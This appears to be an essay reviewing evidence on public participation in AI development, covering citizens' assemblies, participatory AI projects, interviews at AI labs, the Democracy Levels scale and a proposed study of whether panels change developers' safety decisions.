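The evidence that participation makes people trust the result, as its supporters often claim, is better for people who take part than for everyone else. BCSDN's *Research shows citizens assemblies strengthen democratic participation* describes a review of 66 studies from 24 countries by the organisation People Powered. The review found that assemblies improve members' political knowledge and their confidence that they can make a difference. It also found that assemblies "can" increase public trust, but one positive study would be enough to support that claim.

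*Impacts of citizens' assemblies*, by the campaign group Mehr Demokratie, refers to "consistent evidence" that people who merely learn about an assembly come to trust their government and fellow citizens more. *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* (van der Does and Jacquet, 2023) is more cautious, calling it ambiguous how much these small forums matter for mass democracy. Effects on non-participants matter most for AI, because a panel of 100 people is too small to raise public trust in a developer through its members alone.

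Comparing members' views before and after an assembly is not enough to show that taking part changed them. People who give up several weekends for politics may be unusually willing to trust institutions, and their opinions might have changed over the same months anyway. An experiment avoids both problems by assigning people to groups at random. In the study by Lee and colleagues, participants thought an algorithm's division of goods was fairer after they had discussed alternatives. But the study compared the same people before and after the discussion, without random assignment, so it can't fully separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of having more time to think.

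Researchers could test the effect of merely hearing about a citizens' panel by describing the same safety rule to everyone in a sample. They would tell half that the company had set the rule by itself and the other half that it had adopted a panel's proposal. With 1,000 people in each group and around 50% accepting the rule, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.4 percentage points, so the experiment could just detect a 5-point gain. With 200 in each group, the margin would be almost 10 points, so finding no effect wouldn't show that there is none.

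The researchers should also test a version in which the company ignores the panel. A company that consults people and then overrules them might be trusted less than one that never asked, and averaging the results with those from companies that followed the panel would hide the damage. The researchers should ask what each person thinks of the rule itself. People who wanted a strict rule will probably accept one whoever wrote it, so the study should focus on whether people who dislike the rule accept it more readily when it comes from a panel.

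None of this shows whether the trust is deserved. People would be worse off if a panel led them to trust a company whose safeguards did not work.

### Participation in AI projects

Studies of participation in AI have mostly looked at how much influence participants had over a system's design. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) summarise several of them in *Participatory AI*. Delgado and colleagues analysed published projects and interviewed practitioners, and found that most participation came after developers had made the main design decisions. Corbett and colleagues applied Arnstein's ladder to recent research, and found that most of it informed or consulted people without giving them any control.

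Nekoto and colleagues built translation systems for more than 30 African languages with contributors who had no formal training, which shows that participation can work on a large scale. But the project needed knowledge that only speakers of those languages had, and developers of the most advanced models may not feel they need the public in the same way.

In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) measured what participation changed in a Montréal project. He worked with 30 community organisations for two years to define what makes a public space inclusive. Participants compared 37,710 pairs of images, and he used their choices to adjust an existing image-generating model. Residents at a workshop then made 2,100 judgments comparing the adjusted model with the original.

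The adjusted model won 700 of these judgments and the original won 300, while 1,100 were neutral. The adjusted model therefore won 70% of the non-neutral judgments but only a third of the total. Comparing it with the original is a strength, since the original shows what the images would have looked like without the project. But the comparison doesn't isolate the communities' contribution, because adjusting the model to the choices of 30 architects might have done just as well. The test also covered only pictures of streets, so it doesn't show whether the project affected what the city built.

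### Inside the AI labs, 2022 to 2023

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) gives the best account of why companies made so little use of participation. Between September 2022 and January 2023, the researchers interviewed nine people at commercial AI labs, from start-ups to large companies, and three outside experts. They chose most of the interviewees for their known interest in the subject.

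Even so, most interviewees could name more methods than they had used. They had heard of citizens' juries and co-design, but they most often mentioned asking people outside the company, generally specialists, to comment on a product. Groves and colleagues conclude that the labs probably used participatory methods very little. Nine interviews can't show how common these methods are across the industry, but the interviewees had a special interest in participation, so they were more likely than their colleagues to know of examples.

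The interviewees described several obstacles:

- **Cost.** Good participation takes time and money before it produces anything useful, and few staff had been trained for it.
- **Incentives.** Staff had to justify the work by its effect on revenue, and one doubted that shareholders would complain if nobody did it.
- **Isolation.** It was often unclear who was responsible for participation, and overstretched staff did not know what other teams had tried.
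- **Secrecy.** Publishing the methods might give away commercially valuable information or attract bad publicity.

One interviewee from a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Seeking a different answer is worse than ignoring participants, because the company could then present its own view as the public's.

Useful feedback was also harder to get on general-purpose models. People gave clear feedback on a specific product, but one discussion of the benefits and harms of AI in general lacked focus, and the company did not find it useful. Organisers of a panel on AI safety would probably do better to give it a particular decision, such as how reliable a safeguard must be before release.

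These interviews took place before OpenAI announced its grants for democratic input in May 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. In *Going public* (2023), a longer version of the study, Groves notes that Microsoft and Meta had since closed teams that might have run such projects.

Evidence on whether the obstacles persist is indirect. Secrecy has eased in at least some cases, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both published data from their exercises. Cost is unlikely to be decisive now for companies that raise tens of billions of dollars. The findings of OpenAI's study could also feed into its model rules, so the researchers who ran it were not cut off from the product.

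The problem of incentives seems to have lasted longest. The changes OpenAI is known to have adopted from that study required little of it, and safety frameworks still don't require anyone to consult the public about risk. Elmqvist and colleagues also write that community-based processes can't realistically overcome the capital and scale needed to take part in training the largest models. That is true of the engineering, but a panel can decide what risk it would accept without those resources.

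### The Democracy Levels

An organisation that wants to give outsiders more power could use the Democracy Levels, a scale from *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025). The scale describes how much decision-making an organisation has handed over, an idea taken from the levels of automation for self-driving cars, which describe how much of the driving a person has handed over. It has three levels for handing over a decision, while the participation spectrum has one, because an organisation can agree to obey a panel and still decide whether there will ever be another.

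To see how the scale works, suppose a developer has to decide how long its AI agents may work on the open internet before a person checks their work.

| Level | What the organisation has handed over | The rule on agents |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Staff choose eight hours |
| L1 | Advice | A panel suggests two hours, and staff settle on five |
| L2 | A complete decision, which stands unless the organisation amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance | The panel's two-hour limit takes effect unless the company's safety committee objects on published grounds |
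| L3 | A binding decision | Two hours, with no veto unless an agreed procedure finds the limit unworkable |
| L4 | Binding decisions that start automatically | A new panel meets before the release of every more capable agent |
| L5 | Control over the process itself | Standing public bodies, which check each other, decide when panels meet and how they work |

If the company called the limit binding but kept the right to drop it for any reason, it would be at L1. To reach L2, it would have to say beforehand what could justify a veto. Ovadya and colleagues similarly place Anthropic's public constitution experiment at L1 because Anthropic had not fixed in advance how it would accept or reject the results. They also put Meta's Community Forums at L1.

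A high level of participation can apply to a very small decision. Meta's Oversight Board is at L4 for individual posts but only at L1 for its policy advice. The agent developer could be at L4 on working hours and at L0 on whether to build a more capable agent.

A higher level is not always better. Obeying the panel on agents could be dangerous if it heard only from the company's sales staff. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess separately whether members are representative and well informed, whether the organisation can carry out the decision, and whether the public accepts the process. The Oversight Board, for example, was not designed to represent the public.

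The levels describe formal power, which is different from influence. A binding panel that chose a two-hour limit would have changed nothing if the company was already planning that limit, while an advisory panel that moved the company from eight hours to five would have changed the decision.

### The missing study of AI safety decisions

None of these studies examined a decision about risk tolerance, a risk threshold or the release of an advanced model. Aaronson and Moreno studied government consultations on AI, but the policies involved did not set limits for particular models. The evidence from climate and transport is useful for its methods, but it is a poor guide to how often participation would change a developer's decision, since a developer faces no election and may have only weeks to decide.

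A developer could make such a study possible with little extra work. It would write down its provisional decision and its reasons before a panel met, and give them to an outside evaluator. After the panel, it would publish both the provisional and the final decision. Readers could then see what had changed, though the change might be due to new test results rather than the panel.

For smaller decisions, a company could deal with that problem by choosing at random which ones go to panels. Suppose it sends panels ten of 20 similar choices about how agents behave by default. If it changes its provisional decision in six of those ten cases and in only two of the other ten, the panels probably made a difference. But with so few cases, a gap at least that large would appear about 17% of the time even if the panels had no effect, so several companies would have to pool their results. Major releases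 are too rare and too different from each other for this method, so researchers would need to trace the history of each one.

A company could also cheat by recording a reckless provisional decision it never meant to carry out, and then appearing to give way. An evaluator would have a good chance of noticing this only with access to internal discussions, not just the document the company handed over.
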